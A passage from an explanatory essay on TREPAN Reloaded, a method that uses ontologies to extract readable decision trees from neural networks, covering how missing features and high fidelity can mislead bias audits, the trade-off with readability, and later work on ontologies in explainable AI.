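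A missing feature is harder to interpret in this tree than in an ordinary one. Education's absence from this tree shows only that nobody put it in the ontology, whereas an ordinary tree algorithm would have considered education at every node and found something better. A lender could exploit this by leaving gender out of the ontology, which would guarantee that gender never appears in the tree.

High fidelity does not solve the problem. The two kinds of loan tree each disagree with the network on a little over 7% of applicants, so on average they agree with each other on at least 85%, even though only one of the algorithms could use credit history. The network may barely use credit history, other features may stand in for it, or credit history may decide only a small number of cases. If the network refused 60 of 1,000 applicants only because of their credit history, a tree that matched it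 on only the other 940 would have a fidelity of 94% without any sign of the rule behind those 60 refusals.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* describes the main challenge for surrogates as determining how accurately the tree represents the relevant parts of the model. For this auditor, the relevant part is the effect of gender, which average agreement measures poorly. *ReasonX* also has to assume high fidelity to apply conclusions about a surrogate tree to the model. The loan trees have fairly high fidelity, but they don't show which features the network uses. The direct test is to change only each applicant's gender, run the network again, and see how often the answer changes.

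The missing features also affect the empowerment task, in which participants had to find an action that would change the tree's decision. If the network refuses an applicant because of credit history, but the tree's decision depends on family size or income, a smaller family or a higher income may change the tree's decision without helping the applicant.

### Is the trade worth it?

Confalonieri et al. argued in the 2020 paper that such a small loss of fidelity is "well worth it" if people can understand the explanation. They added that anyone unwilling to give up any fidelity would have to keep the original network, which nobody can read. The 2021 paper makes the slightly more cautious claim that better understanding will make up for the loss in many applications.

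This is a fair answer to someone who objects only to the lost percentage point. Every readable surrogate loses some fidelity, and a tree that people misread 22% of the time isn't a very good explanation either. But it doesn't answer the objection about missing features, which would apply even if fidelity had not fallen. People can read a tree quickly and correctly and still form a false idea of what the network relies on. None of the four tasks tested for this, because every question was about the tree.

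Confalonieri and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an ontology covering the features, which someone must build if none exists. They also suggest using extracted trees to find bias, and give gender in the loan trees as an example of a feature that might be undesirable. Ordinary TREPAN would be safer for finding bias, since it does not favour any feature in advance.

Some small changes would make TREPAN Reloaded safer for this purpose too. The program could require a concept for every feature before it runs, or give any feature without one the same weight as the most specific concepts. It could also use the ontology only to choose between features whose ordinary gains are almost equal. That would keep some of the preference for general concepts without letting a weak feature displace a strong one. Printing the ordinary gains beside each split would at least show readers where the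 ontology changed the choice.

### Later work on ontologies in explanations

An ontology can also help choose the inputs. Confalonieri and colleagues describe Doctor XAI, a method by Panigutti and colleagues for explaining a network that predicts a patient's next visit. The method uses a medical ontology to find similar patients, creates artificial variations on their records, and fits a tree to the network's predictions. The explanations could be more faithful than ones made without the ontology, though the researchers did not test them on readers. This use of an ontology doesn't bar any feature from the tree.

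Confalonieri, Galliani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Knowledge-driven Distillation and Explanation of Black-box Models*, discuss TREPAN Reloaded alongside another kind of surrogate, the weighted threshold expression, which adds up weighted conditions and compares the total with a threshold, as the oblique splits described earlier do. In their example, a score sheet from Florida, possession of cocaine as the main offence counts 16 points, a moderate injury to a victim counts 18, and prison is compulsory above 44. They expect trees to be easier to follow for a single case, and threshold expressions to show more clearly how changing one feature would affect the result. They planned a user study to compare the two.

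Righetti, Porello and Confalonieri (2022), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Tooth Expressions*, tested threshold expressions on people, comparing them with sets of "and" rules joined by "or". People generally worked faster with the threshold expressions, and those less familiar with logic found them easier to understand. This gives some support to TREPAN's original splits, because it suggests that people find a count easier to work with than a list of all the combinations that satisfy it. But the study didn't compare threshold expressions with trees, so it doesn't show that people would prefer one M-of-N test to a small tree of ordinary splits.

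The effort of building ontologies remains a practical obstacle. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, distinguish three uses for them: as a shared model of what an explanation contains, as a source of common-sense knowledge, and as a way to make explanations more general or more specific. The later version, *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explanations for Neuro-symbolic AI*, places TREPAN Reloaded under common-sense knowledge and lists matching data to concepts as one of the main difficulties with that use. Writing a new ontology for every data set can take too long. Software can help link features to large general ontologies, but a person still has to supervise and correct the links.

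The third use would avoid some of TREPAN Reloaded's problems, because it can change the wording after extraction without affecting the choice of features. In Confalonieri and Guizzardi's example of a heart attack prediction, a doctor would see the patient's type of chest pain, the slope of the electrocardiogram and a risk of 89%, while a patient would see only "high blood pressure" and "high risk". The doctor's version remains available for checking. But the simpler version is only as good as the ontology's definitions. The ontology in this example defines high blood pressure as asymptomatic chest pain together with an upward slope, which may be meant only as an illustration but would mislead a real patient.

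User studies are still rare in this field. In *Sobre a Interação entre Inteligência Artificial Explicável (XAI) e Ontologias* (March 2026), Maddalena, Baião and colleagues reviewed 31 articles on ontologies and explainable AI. They found signs that ontologies make explanations more transparent and increase trust, but most of the studies had not systematically tested whether users understood the explanations or found them useful. They did not include either TREPAN Reloaded paper, so there is slightly more evidence than their review suggests. They call for more user studies and for standard benchmarks for comparing methods.
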